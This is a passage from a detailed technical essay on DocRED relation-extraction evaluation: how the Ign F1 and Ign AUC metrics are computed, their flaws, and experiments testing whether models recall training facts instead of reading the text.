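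Ign F1 comes out too high when a model memorises training facts, because memorisation raises recall on seen facts. Suppose the model in the example recalls a 28th seen fact, with nothing else changed. F1 rises from 0.632 to 0.639 and Ign F1 from 0.559 to 0.564, while the unseen-only F1 stays at 0.496. Ign F1 rises by about 60% as much as F1, even though it is supposed to ignore that fact. A model that found only seen facts would have an Ign F1 of zero, because its Ign precision would be zero. But once a model finds some unseen facts, recalling seen ones raises its Ign F1.

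The unseen-only F1 can also be higher than the ordinary F1. Ordinary F1 is 2c/(n + G). Removing the seen facts subtracts 2s from the top of this fraction, and subtracts s plus the number of seen test facts from the bottom. The fraction goes up if

2s / (s + number of seen test facts) < F1

In the example, the left side is 54/57, or 0.947, far above the F1 of 0.632, so the score falls. It would rise for a model that did much worse on seen facts than on unseen ones.

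Sun gives the name Ign F1 to a score of this kind, which drops the seen facts from the labels before recomputing F1. It can therefore appear in a table beside official Ign F1 scores, although the two are not comparable. Sun notes that this score can exceed F1. On DocRED's development set, GPT-5.2 scored 0.298 on F1 and 0.289 on Sun's Ign F1, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model prompted without examples, scored 0.161 and 0.167. Sun had not trained either model on DocRED for these runs, so there was no particular reason for them to do better on facts from its training set.

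### Ign AUC

Yao and colleagues also report Ign AUC, where AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A DocRED model gives every candidate triple a probability, and developers choose a threshold above which a candidate becomes a prediction. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas F1 measures it at one.

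To compute AUC, the training script sorts all the candidates from most to least probable. The development set has about 38 million candidates, 96 for each entity pair. The script computes precision and recall after each candidate, joins the resulting points with straight lines and measures the area under them. For Ign AUC, it replaces precision with Ign precision and leaves recall unchanged, as it does for Ign F1. It sets Ign precision to zero until it reaches a correct candidate that is not a seen fact.

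Suppose a test set has four facts, two of them seen, and the model ranks five candidates like this:

| Rank | Candidate | Precision | Ign precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, seen | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Correct, unseen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Correct, seen | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Correct, unseen | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The area is 0.62 with ordinary precision and 0.40 with Ign precision. The fourth candidate shows the effect of the mixed formula, which corrects precision but not recall. It is a seen fact, so Ign precision stays at 0.50, but recall still rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and extends the curve. If the script had also corrected recall, this candidate would not have changed the curve.

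The script also computes F1 at every cut-off in this ranked list and keeps the highest value. It prints both the highest Ign F1 at any cut-off and the Ign F1 at the cut-off chosen for F1. These can differ because the best cut-off for F1 may not be the best for Ign F1. The highest Ign F1 can't exceed the highest F1, since Ign F1 is no greater than F1 at each cut-off.

The official scoring program can't compute Ign AUC because the prediction files it reads contain no probabilities. This is probably why many later papers, including that of Guo and colleagues, report only F1 and Ign F1.

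### Two lists of training facts

The scoring program prints two versions of Ign F1, one using the list of human-labelled training facts and one using the list of distantly supervised training facts. Only s differs between them, but the effect can be large. If 27 of the 60 correct predictions in the example are in the human-labelled list and 45 are in the distantly supervised list, Ign F1 for the same predictions is 0.559 with the first list and 0.429 with the second.

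The training script uses the list that matches the model's training data. The scoring program receives only the predictions, so researchers have to pick the appropriate number themselves, and papers often don't say which one they picked. *A Survey of Document-Level Information Extraction* refers to the annotated training set, while *PromptRE* (2023) says the score ignores samples in the distantly supervised set. *PromptRE* doesn't use any distantly labelled data, so if that description is accurate, its Ign F1 leaves out facts because they appear in documents the method never used.

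The choice of fact list is harder for models trained on both the human-labelled and the distantly supervised data. Guo and colleagues trained one version of DORE on the human-labelled documents alone, and it scored 60.67% F1 and 58.44% Ign F1 on the test set. Another version, trained first on the distantly supervised data, scored 65.26% and 63.26%. The gap between F1 and Ign F1 is about two points for both versions. The distantly supervised list has about 25 times as many distinct facts as the human-labelled one, so using it should have removed many more correct predictions and widened the gap. Guo and colleagues therefore probably used the human-labelled list for both versions. If so, the precision in the second version's Ign F1 still counts correct predictions of facts that appeared only in the distantly supervised data.

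The program also saves each list to disk the first time it runs and reuses the saved copy afterwards. If the training file changes but keeps its name, the program will keep using the old facts until someone deletes the saved list.

### How the formula spread

Researchers get DocRED test scores from the competition server, which runs the official program, so a paper's description of Ign F1 has no effect on the test scores it reports. For example, *Relation-Specific Attentions over Entity Mentions* describes what Ign F1 excludes in a way that doesn't match the code, but all its DocRED test scores came from the server.

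Development scores depend on the code each research group runs, and groups often adapt each other's. The code for *KD DocRE*, a 2022 extraction system, is partly adapted from an earlier system, ATLOP, and writes its test predictions in the official format for upload. Copying code is sensible because it keeps scores comparable, but it also passes the mixed formula from one project to the next without anyone having to choose it.

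One such copy is on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, datasets and evaluation code. It reimplements Yao and colleagues' scorer as a loadable module, with the same Ign precision and uncorrected recall. It uses only the human-labelled training facts, and the lines for the distantly supervised list are disabled. The module also returns precision and recall, from which users can work out how many of the correct predictions were seen facts.

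The module takes the training data as a separate, optional input. If the user doesn't supply it, the list of training facts is empty, no prediction counts as seen, and the module reports an Ign F1 equal to F1 without any warning.

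## What the gap between F1 and Ign F1 measures

The gap between F1 and Ign F1 grows when a model memorises training facts, but it also depends on how many mistakes the model makes, how long the list of training facts is, and how many true facts the annotators missed. Yao and colleagues published the two scores side by side and took a large gap as a sign that shared facts had inflated F1. But a model with a five-point gap in one paper has not necessarily memorised more than a model with a two-point gap in another.

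### The first results

Yao and colleagues tested four neural networks. The CNN looks at short runs of neighbouring words, the LSTM reads the text in order, the BiLSTM reads it in both directions, and the Context-Aware model also uses other relations in the text. They trained each network once on the human-labelled documents and once on the distantly supervised ones. These are the development scores, in percent:

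| Training data | Model | F1 | Ign F1 | Gap | AUC | Ign AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | CNN | 43.45 | 41.58 | 1.87 | 39.39 | 36.85 |
| Human-labelled | LSTM | 50.68 | 48.44 | 2.24 | 49.48 | 46.62 |
| Human-labelled | BiLSTM | 50.94 | 48.87 | 2.07 | 50.26 | 47.61 |
| Human-labelled | Context-Aware | 51.09 | 48.94 | 2.15 | 50.17 | 47.22 |
| Distant | CNN | 42.76 | 33.24 | 9.52 | 37.99 | 23.17 |
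| Distant | LSTM | 49.92 | 39.37 | 10.55 | 42.79 | 22.39 |
| Distant | BiLSTM | 51.72 | 41.44 | 10.28 | 44.44 | 23.21 |
| Distant | Context-Aware | 51.39 | 40.47 | 10.92 | 43.00 | 22.56 |

The gap is about two points for every model trained on human labels and about ten for every model trained on distant labels, even though the CNN is more than six points behind the others on F1. So the gap seems to reflect the data more than the model.

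The distantly trained BiLSTM scores slightly higher than the human-trained one on F1 but 7.4 points lower on Ign F1. Yao and colleagues concluded that overlap biases F1 and that researchers need to report Ign F1 as well. But the two BiLSTMs learned from different data, and Yao and colleagues' training script also checked each one against the facts in its own training set, 34,715 for the human-trained model and 881,298 for the distantly trained one. Yao and colleagues published no score for a human-trained model checked against the longer list, which would have separated the effect of the training data from the effect of the list.

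The longer, distantly labelled list was bound to match far more test facts. By the published averages, about 11 of a document's 12.5 or so triples are Wikidata proposals that annotators kept, so most of DocRED's labelled facts are Wikidata facts. The distant labels also come from Wikidata, and a fact enters the distant list if its two entities appear together in any of 101,873 other articles.

For the distantly trained BiLSTM, the correction cut F1 by a fifth and AUC by nearly half, from 44.44 to 23.21. F1 fell less partly because it averages precision with recall, which the correction doesn't change. AUC also covers the model's most confident predictions. Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 most confident predictions are correct, and 800 of those are seen facts. Precision at that point is 0.90, but Ign precision, which excludes those 800, is 100/200, or 0.50. The large drop in AUC suggests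 that seen facts were especially common among the BiLSTM's most confident predictions.

### Estimating the overlap

Counting facts separately in the training, development and test sets gave 2,252 too many, so at most 2,252 of the 23,891 development and test facts (9.4%) also occur in the human-labelled training documents. If shared facts are spread over documents at random, about one in seven of the extra counts comes from facts that only the development and test sets share, which lowers the estimate to roughly 8%. DocRED's scoring program may find somewhat more overlap, since it counts every labelled instance and accepts a match on any pair of names.

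Putting the scores into the previous section's formula gives a separate estimate of the share of a model's correct predictions that are seen facts. Yao and colleagues published no precision or recall for the BiLSTMs in the table. If precision and recall were equal, about 15% of the human-trained BiLSTM's correct predictions were seen facts, compared with about 51% for the distantly trained one. If recall was instead between 45% and 60%, the shares were 12–19% and 44–60%, respectively.

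The 15% is well above the share of seen facts in the development and test sets, which is at most 9.4%. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that the human-trained BiLSTM found about 80% of the seen facts and 48% of the unseen ones. Memorisation would produce that difference, but it would also arise if seen facts were easier to extract from the text. Only experiments that alter the text can distinguish the two explanations. The difference would be smaller if the scoring program matched facts more loosely.

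### A gap without memorisation

A gap appears even when a model does no better on seen facts than on unseen ones. The previous section's example had 100 labelled facts, 30 of them seen, and a model that made 90 predictions and got 60 right. If 18 of those correct predictions are seen facts and 42 are unseen, the model has found 60% of each group. Its F1 is still 0.632, but its Ign precision is 42/72, or 0.583, and its Ign F1 is 0.592.

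The four-point gap comes from the 30 wrong predictions. Ign precision removes the 18 seen facts from the correct predictions but removes none of the errors, leaving 42 correct predictions and all 30 errors. If the program also removed 30% of the errors, in proportion to the seen facts, precision would be 42/63, or 0.667, and the gap would disappear. The unseen-only F1 has the same gap. It is also 0.592, because it uses the same precision and recall is 60% either way.

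If a share q of the test facts is seen and the model finds seen and unseen facts equally often, then

Ign precision = precision × (1 − q) / (1 − q × precision)

By this calculation, a BiLSTM that memorised nothing would have had a gap of about 1.3 points in the 2019 results, with q at 9.4% and precision and recall both at 50.94%. The actual gap was 2.1 points. If the scoring program's looser matching put q at 15%, the same model would have had the full 2.1-point gap.

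The ten-point gap is harder to interpret. If 51% of the development facts were on the distant list, a BiLSTM with no advantage on seen facts would have shown the same gap. If the list contained only 30% of them, the BiLSTM must have found seen facts much more often than unseen ones. We can't tell which is the case from F1 and Ign F1 alone. The official training script counts the unseen facts in the test labels, so anyone who runs it could publish that count.

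The baseline also affects comparisons between models. *DOREMI* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) improves the distant labels for rare relations by combining the predictions of five models and having people label the triples on which those models disagree most. Menotti and colleagues tested the new labels by training several systems on them, including ATLOP, from *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2021). On relations with fewer than 100 training examples, ATLOP's precision was 42.0% with the DOREMI labels, 76% higher than the 23.9% it reached with labels from UGDRE, a rival method that drops labels when a model is unsure of them. Its Ign precision was 33.2% with the DOREMI labels and 14.0% with the UGDRE labels, a gain of 138%, which Menotti and colleagues take as a sign of better generalisation to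 new entity pairs.

Much of the extra gain comes from the formula. Ign precision magnifies any difference in ordinary precision, because it counts the same errors against fewer correct predictions. If seen facts had made up 48% of the correct predictions in both cases, as they did with UGDRE, the gain would still have been about 95%. The rest reflects a difference in the correct predictions themselves, since only 31% of them were seen facts with DOREMI. Recall also fell by about half, from 46.0% to 23.6%.

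### Facts the annotators missed

Some predictions counted as errors in these calculations are correct. DocRED's annotators mostly reviewed machine proposals, and they usually left out true facts that had not been proposed. If a model extracts one of these facts from a test document, the prediction is counted as wrong.

Tan and colleagues created Re-DocRED by re-annotating 4,053 DocRED documents to add the missing triples. According to *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026), three extraction systems proposed candidates and human annotators refined them. The average number of triples per document rose from 12.5 to 28.1 in the training set and from 12.3 to almost 35 in the development set, so DocRED had omitted nearly two thirds of the facts in the development documents. Re-DocRED split these documents into its own development and test sets.

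A large share of the missing facts were inverse facts. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello) counts how often a document contains a triple such as (Sweden, capital, Stockholm) but not its inverse, (Stockholm, capital of, Sweden). In DocRED's human-labelled training set, the inverse was missing for 64% of the triples that should have one, compared with 8% in Re-DocRED's training set.

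Missing labels widen the gap between F1 and Ign F1 because they cause some true predictions to be counted as wrong. For a fixed number of predictions and of seen facts among the correct ones, the difference between precision and Ign precision is proportional to the number of wrong predictions. In the original example, 27 of the 60 correct predictions were seen facts, and the difference was 0.143. If 15 of the 30 wrong predictions were unseen true facts that the annotators had missed, completing the labels would halve the difference to 0.071.

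The omissions are probably not random, either. *DOREMI* notes that Wikidata tends to favour frequently mentioned concepts, and popular entities are the most likely to recur in the training documents. If so, seen facts make up a larger share of DocRED's labels than of all the facts in the documents.

Re-DocRED is still incomplete. Heng and colleagues applied rules for inverse relations and for relations that tend to occur together, which added 24,810 triples (29%) to the training set and 4,844 to the test set. They then trained AutoRE, a system based on a language model, on the larger training set. Its precision was 47.5% against Re-DocRED's test labels and 65.9% against the completed ones, and its recall was 50.0% and 51.8%. The change in test labels alone therefore raised precision by 18 points. Some of this gain was expected, because the same rules had completed both the training and the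 test labels, and AutoRE had learned to apply them. Still, errors fell from 52% of its predictions to 34%. If none of the predictions that became correct were seen facts, the gap between its precision and Ign precision would have shrunk by about a third.

### Scores on DocRED and Re-DocRED

Systems now score much higher than the 2019 models on both datasets. The table shows test scores that *Relation as a Prior* compiled in 2025. BERT-base is a 2018 language model that turns text into numerical representations, and systems built on it calculate a score for every pair of entities. The LLaMA and Qwen models are larger and write their answers as text. Their results come from the paper's own experiments.

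| System | DocRED F1 | DocRED Ign F1 | Re-DocRED F1 | Re-DocRED Ign F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP, BERT-base | 61.30 | 59.31 | 77.73 | 76.94 |
| DREEAM, BERT-base | 61.13 | 59.12 | 77.94 | 77.34 |
| AutoRE, LLaMA3-8B | 45.96 | 45.10 | 51.97 | 51.55 |
| *Relation as a Prior*, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.93 | 41.22 | 50.72 | 50.64 |
| *Relation as a Prior*, LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 42.54 | 41.23 | 49.86 | 49.82 |
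| DocGNRE, LLaMA3-8B | 12.35 | 12.69 | 9.39 | 11.03 |

Larger versions of the pair-scoring systems do better still. On HyperAI's leaderboard *Relation Extraction On Docred*, DREEAM ranks first with 67.53 F1 and 65.47 Ign F1, followed by KD-DocRE with 67.28 and 65.24. The next three systems score between 64.8 and 65.9 F1. For all five, F1 is 1.7 to 2.1 points higher than Ign F1, and the order is the same on both scores. The gap has hardly changed since the BiLSTM of 2019, although F1 has risen by about 16 points.

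The language models in the table are small and fine-tuned. Missing labels probably lower scores more for a model like GPT-5.2, which Sun tested without training it on DocRED, because it has had no chance to learn which true facts DocRED's annotators tended to leave out.

Some of the Ign F1 scores in the table can't come from the official formula, which never gives an Ign F1 higher than F1. DocGNRE has a higher Ign F1 than F1 in three of the four test and development comparisons where the paper reports both. The columns may be swapped, or the program may have used another formula.

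The gaps of 0.08 and 0.04 for two of the language models on Re-DocRED are also suspicious. If these models have equal precision and recall, about half their predictions are wrong, and their gaps could be this small only if well under 1% of their correct predictions were seen facts. On DocRED, four versions of the *Relation as a Prior* system have test gaps at least twice as large as their development gaps. The LLaMA3.1-8B version has a test gap of 2.65 and a development gap of 0.06. Random splits of the same collection shouldn't differ that much. The code that produced the development scores may have used a different list of training facts than the competition server did, or a nearly empty one.

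### Models that also learn from distant documents

The top systems on the leaderboard train on both distantly supervised and human-labelled documents. DREEAM, for example, trains on the distantly supervised documents first. As with DORE, the published gaps indicate that the Ign F1 scores exclude only facts from the human-labelled documents.

Assuming DREEAM's precision and recall were equal, its gap of 2.06 points means that about 16% of its correct predictions were on the list, close to the 15% for the human-trained BiLSTM of 2019. The share is much higher for models scored against the distant list. Menotti and colleagues trained ATLOP and DREEAM on the raw distant labels, without the later round of human-labelled data, and tested them on DocRED's development set. The version of DREEAM built on the larger language model RoBERTa scored 54.74 F1 and 45.12 Ign F1, a gap of 9.6 points. They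 also report precision, so the seen share can be calculated without assuming that precision equals recall, and it is 50%.

Menotti and colleagues describe the score as excluding entity pairs observed in training. This doesn't identify which list they used, but it was probably the distantly supervised one, judging by their results. Their ATLOP with BERT-base found 57% of the development facts, and 52% of those were on the list. The list therefore covered at least 30% of all the development facts, far more than the roughly 9% that the human-labelled documents could supply.

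The leaderboard's DREEAM found about 68% of the test facts, and 16% of the facts it found were seen. If its score had been computed with a list of that size, it would have found little more than a third of the seen facts and about four fifths of the unseen ones. A model trained on the documents the list comes from is unlikely to be so much worse at the facts in them, so the leaderboard score almost certainly uses the human-labelled list.

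The choice of list strongly affects the score. If half of DREEAM's correct predictions were on the distant list, as they were for the version without human-labelled data, its Ign F1 would be about 58 instead of 65.5. The lower score wouldn't mean that DREEAM had recalled those facts without reading.

### Why the gaps on Re-DocRED differ

ATLOP's gap on DocRED is 2.0 points, and on Re-DocRED it is 0.8. Part of the drop follows from the more complete labels, because ATLOP makes fewer errors against them. If the share of seen facts among its correct predictions had stayed at 15%, its higher precision would have reduced the gap to about 1.5 points. The rest of the drop requires the share to have fallen to about 8%. (Both shares assume equal precision and recall.)

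That is surprising, because Re-DocRED has more than twice as many training facts for a test fact to match. One explanation is that the added facts involve less popular entities, which seldom appear in two documents. An outdated list of training facts would have a similar effect, since the list would stay short while the number of test labels nearly tripled. *ATLOP*'s evaluation code allows this, because it always builds its list from train_annotated.json, even if the model was trained on a different file. Someone who trained on Re-DocRED but left the DocRED file or its saved list in place would get the old facts without a warning, though nothing in the code shows that anyone did this.

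Menotti and colleagues report the largest gaps on Re-DocRED. The table shows their results for the RoBERTa version of DREEAM with four sets of labels for the distant documents. The last column is calculated from precision and Ign precision.

| Distant labels | Precision | Ign precision | Recall | F1 | Ign F1 | Gap | Seen share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7 | 69.6 | 28.6 | 42.4 | 40.6 | 1.8 | 49% |
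| UGDRE | 84.6 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 2.1 | 28% |
| DOREMI | 79.4 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 70.8 | 5.1 | 42% |
| DOREMI for rare relations, UGDRE for the rest | 87.7 | 83.5 | 67.4 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 1.6 | 29% |

The model trained on the original labels has one of the smallest gaps and the highest seen share. It finds only 29% of the facts, and with recall that low, a 12-point fall in precision lowers F1 by less than two points. Seen facts were a larger share of what it found than of what the model trained on DOREMI's labels found, but a reader comparing only the gaps would think it relied on them far less.

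The UGDRE and DOREMI rows have almost the same recall, so recall can't explain why the gap is 2.1 for UGDRE and 5.1 for DOREMI. Re-DocRED's test set has 17,448 triples, and each model found about 12,700 of them. By the calculation above, about 3,500 of the UGDRE model's correct predictions were seen facts, compared with about 5,400 of the DOREMI model's.

If both models were scored with the same list of seen facts, that list would contain at least 5,400 of the test facts, and the UGDRE model would have found at most 65% of the seen facts and at least 76% of the unseen ones. That would be odd for a model trained on the distant documents, unless UGDRE's filtering had removed many of the labels that repeat. It would be less odd if each model were scored with a list built from its own labels. DOREMI's labels for the Re-DocRED experiments contain 4.2 million triples, nearly three times as many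 as the original distant set.

The other experiments also hint that the lists differ. With DOREMI's labels, the seen share is 42–43% for both ATLOP and DREEAM, with BERT or RoBERTa, on both DocRED and Re-DocRED. With UGDRE's labels, it is 46–49% on DocRED and 28–29% on Re-DocRED. A change of test set alone should shift the seen share under both sets of labels. But UGDRE's labels for the two datasets may also differ in ways that change what a model learns, and we can't rule that out from the published scores. The 5.1-point gap is therefore weak evidence that DOREMI's labels encourage memorisation, and comparing it with DREEAM's published gap of 0.6 is not fair.

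## Whether models recall facts instead of reading them

The gap between F1 and Ign F1 can't show whether a model recalls facts seen in training or just extracts them more easily from the text. To find out, researchers have reversed what a test sentence states, replaced its names or hidden the words that support a fact, then checked whether the model's output changed as it should.

### How far a rule gets without reading

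Taillé and colleagues ran four systems on three sets of labelled sentences and split the test relations into the exact, partial and new categories described earlier. The shares, in that order, were 23%, 34% and 43% in CoNLL04, 23%, 63% and 14% in ACE05, and under 1%, 30% and 69% in SciERC, which contains scientific text.

For comparison, they wrote a rule that ignores the sentence. If a name or a triple appears in the training set, the rule gives it the label it most often had there. Otherwise it predicts nothing. The four systems all build on BERT but use it differently. SpERT finds the names and classifies the relations with one shared model. Ent-SpERT is the same system without its separate summary of the words between the two names. TABTO fills in a table of word pairs, and PURE uses one model to find names and a second to classify relations. These are their F1 scores on CoNLL04, in percent:

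| System | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| Ent-SpERT | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.8 |
| PURE | 89.9 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 68.2 |

On exact matches, the rule does about as well as the trained systems. Its overall score is low because it can't produce any of the other 77% of relations. The two versions of SpERT are also informative. Without the words between the names, the system loses six points on partial matches and four on new relations, but nothing on exact matches. (Ent-SpERT still gets some context, because BERT's representation of a name depends on the sentence around it.)

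The rule of repeating the training label does much worse on ACE05, where it scores 34.3 on exact matches and SpERT scores 82.6. Many of these matches are not real shared facts, so the training label is often wrong, and the systems must have used the sentence to score higher.

A model could produce the pattern in the CoNLL04 table without recalling any triples. These systems have to find the names themselves, and a relation only counts if both names are right. SpERT's F1 for finding names was 95.4 on names seen in training and 81.2 on unseen names. If we treat these as success rates, SpERT would find both names in about 91% of pairs of seen names and 66% of pairs of unseen ones. That gap would account for most of the difference between its scores on exact matches and new relations. The estimate is rough, since a new relation can contain names that occurred elsewhere in training, but it means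 the table alone is weak evidence of recall.

### Reversing the sentence

A second experiment by Taillé and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it keeps the names and changes only their order. They took CoNLL04 test sentences with exactly one "Kill" relation (between two people) or exactly one "Located in" relation (between two places) and swapped the head and tail. A sentence about Lincoln's assassination became "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor."

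The correct triple for this sentence is (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth). The training set contains the reverse, (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), and a model that outputs it contradicts the sentence. The last column of the table shows the F1 each system would get if the old, now false fact were scored as correct.

| Relation | System | Original sentences | Swapped, stated fact | Swapped, old fact |
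|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| Kill | TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| Kill | PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| Located in | SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| Located in | TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| Located in | PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

After the swap, SpERT and TABTO predicted the original "Kill" fact more often than the one the sentence now stated. Poor name recognition can't explain this, since SpERT's score for finding names in these sentences was 91.4 before the swap and 92.6 after it. PURE scored lowest of the three on the original "Kill" sentences but highest on the swapped ones, though its score still fell by about 32 points. It rarely predicted the original fact, so most of its errors were of another kind, such as predicting no relation.

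Taillé and colleagues attribute PURE's advantage to how it represents entities. Its relation classifier can use each entity's type, such as person or location, while SpERT and TABTO use one representation of the entity's words both to find names and to classify relations. Two people have the same type, so a classifier given only their types would have to use the rest of the sentence to determine who killed whom. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of types, because the systems also differ in other ways.

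They also point out that the false answers may come from BERT, which learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before its training on CoNLL04 and may already have associated Booth with killing Lincoln. The swap test can't rule this out because it used every sentence with one suitable relation, whether or not the triple was in the training set. If BERT is the source, the model is still recalling the fact, but removing shared triples from the training set would not stop it, and Ign F1 would not detect it.

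The "Located in" results have another problem, because the heads are mostly cities and the tails mostly countries. Swapping them usually places a country inside a city, which a model might reject without remembering any particular pair. The "Kill" sentences are a better test, although they cover only one relation in one dataset.

### Replacing the names

Most DocRED systems receive the position of every mention and a list of which mentions belong to the same entity, so they only have to choose the relations. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested three such systems on documents with new names in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*. They linked each entity to its Wikidata entry and replaced it with another of the same specific type, such as one boy band with another. If an entity had two names in the document, its replacement also had at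 least two. They changed over 92% of the entities and made five versions of every development and test document.

The best system, NCRL built on RoBERTa, fell from 79.3% to 57.0% F1 on Re-DocRED. Across all three systems and both datasets, the relative drop was between 21% and 31%. It was about twice as large for relations that span several sentences as for relations within one sentence. On the original Re-DocRED documents, NCRL's Ign F1 was only 0.7 points below its F1, so correcting for seen facts removed almost none of this dependence on names from the score.

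When entities were renamed, the systems mostly failed by missing relations. On Re-DocRED, the BERT version of NCRL fell from 84.6% to 81.5% in precision and from 65.5% to 37.3% in recall. This is partly because a DocRED system can only choose relations between entities in the document, so it cannot output the old fact once the old names are gone. Renaming shows how much a model loses without familiar names, whereas the swap test can show when it outputs a false fact.

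Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways a familiar name can help a model. The model may know about the entity, mainly from pre-training, or it may have learned a statistical link between the name and a relation from the labelled training documents. Renaming reduced both. On Re-DocRED, the median number of Wikidata relations per entity fell from 81 to 13, and the share of mentions that also occur in training fell from 27% to 7%. So the drop can't be attributed to DocRED's labels alone.

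Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, took their replacements from Re-DocRED, choosing entities that occur in similar relations and contexts. The resulting texts have real names but false facts. In one, for example, *London Calling* is an album by Marilyn Manson. They trained KD-DocRE on the original documents and found that 68.6% of the facts it extracted correctly were still found after the replacement.

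Modarressi and colleagues conclude that more than 30% of the model's correct output rests on biases about entities and facts. That is probably too high, because the altered documents no longer support some of the labels. They checked 50 of the altered facts by hand, and the new document clearly supported 45 of them. A perfect reader would therefore find about 90% of the facts, which puts the model's shortfall closer to 20 points than 30. With a sample of 50, the true ceiling could be from about 79% to 96%. Some of the original DocRED labels may also have needed outside knowledge. An annotator who knows that Cologne is in Germany may approve that triple even if the article never connects the two, and no reader could recover it once the names are changed.

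Training on altered documents removes much of the problem. Modarressi and colleagues trained KD-DocRE on a mixture of original and altered documents. It kept 88.3% of its correct facts, close to the estimated ceiling, and its F1 on the original test set fell only from 78.0% to 76.3%. Meng and colleagues trained NCRL on both original and renamed documents and penalised it for treating the two versions differently. Its F1 on renamed documents rose from 57.0% to 68.9%, while its F1 on the originals fell by less than two points. Since these models lost so little F1 on the original documents, the text must have supported many of the relations that the versions trained only on originals missed after renaming.

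### Names without a document

Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, gave DocRED systems the names of two entities without the document. The systems still reached an F1 of 53%, about 85% of their normal score. Facts repeated from the human-labelled training documents can explain only part of this, since those documents contain less than a tenth of the development and test facts. Many of the correct answers must have come from pre-training, from the distantly supervised documents that some systems also used, or from general patterns. For example, a person's name beside the name of a country suggests "country of citizenship" even if the model has never seen that person's name.

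*Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) describes a model's error on a TACRED sentence in which farmhands demand that a woman named Bibi convert to Islam, and she refuses. The sentence gives no relation between her and Islam, but the model predicted "religion", and it made the same prediction when given only the two names.

In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) made harder versions of TACRED and two related datasets by replacing the names with others of the same type. They chose the replacements that gave the least hint of the relation, according to a model trained to guess it from names. The score of LUKE, a language model designed to represent entities, fell 26 points on TACRED and nearly 50 on Re-TACRED. Random replacements would probably have lowered the scores less, because they would have given more hints.

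Chen and colleagues reported a much larger drop on DocRED, where KD-DocRE fell from 67.1% to 7.6% after they replaced every entity with a name that never occurs in the training data. Meng and colleagues object that the replacements came from a very limited set of names and changed the types of entities, which made some labels false. For instance, a company can't be someone's place of birth, so a model is right not to predict that relation. When Meng and colleagues kept the types the same, KD-DocRE lost only 14 points on DocRED, so the 60-point drop is a poor measure of recall.

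| Change to the names | Dataset | System | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same specific type | DocRED | KD-DocRE, RoBERTa-large | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Same specific type | Re-DocRED | NCRL, RoBERTa-large | 79.3 | 57.0 |
| Same type, little hint of the relation | TACRED | LUKE | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| Same type, little hint of the relation | Re-TACRED | LUKE | 88.9 | 39.4 |
| Masked names | DocRED | KD-DocRE, RoBERTa | 67.1 | 29.7 |
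| Names shuffled within the document | DocRED | KD-DocRE, RoBERTa | 67.1 | 20.4 |
| Names never seen in training, any type | DocRED | KD-DocRE, RoBERTa | 67.1 | 7.6 |

In *Rethinking Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the text unchanged but corrupted the mention annotations given to DocRED systems. A BERT-based system's score fell from 59.8% to 47.3% when they dropped half of an entity's mentions, 41.5% when they shifted mention boundaries, 25.9% when they assigned mentions to the wrong entity, and 18.3% when they combined the attacks. These are serious weaknesses for real use, where software has to find and group the mentions. But they don't show that the models recall facts, because even a system that read perfectly would make mistakes if it were told that two different people were the same person.

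### Hiding the evidence

The more direct test keeps the names and removes the text that supports the fact. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark the words a reader needs to infer each of 7,342 facts in 699 DocRED documents. The next annotator then tried to infer the relation with those words hidden, and marked more words if they succeeded. They repeated this until nobody could infer the relation without the marked words.

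They then hid the marked words from six systems that had correctly found the relations. A system that read the document should have stopped predicting those relations, but each system kept at least 79% of them. In another test, they reversed the meaning of the evidence by adding "not" after a form of "be" or substituting an antonym, and the systems kept at least 90% of their predictions. The second result is less certain, because changing one word doesn't always make a fact false.

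The systems also relied on different words from the ones people use. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction, ranked the words and compared the ranking with the words people had marked. A system would score 100% on their measure if its top-ranked words were all marked ones, but the systems they could analyse scored below 10%. The most influential tokens included entity names and full stops. These contributions are only estimates, so the hidden-word test is stronger evidence.

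KD-DocRE, which had also trained on the distantly supervised documents, kept 88.7% of its predictions without the evidence, more than any other system. It had the highest F1 on the development set, 67.1% against 64.3% for EIDER, a system that first picks out the sentences supporting a fact. But on 96 documents that other researchers had relabelled from scratch, KD-DocRE scored 45.8% and EIDER 50.0%. One would expect this if KD-DocRE had learned facts and name patterns from the extra documents that help mainly on DocRED's own labels.

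These tests show that the systems often predict relations without using the supporting text. They don't show how often a system is repeating a particular training triple, because Chen and colleagues reported seen and unseen facts together. If a system still predicted many more of the seen facts than the unseen ones after the supporting text was removed, that would be much stronger evidence of recall.

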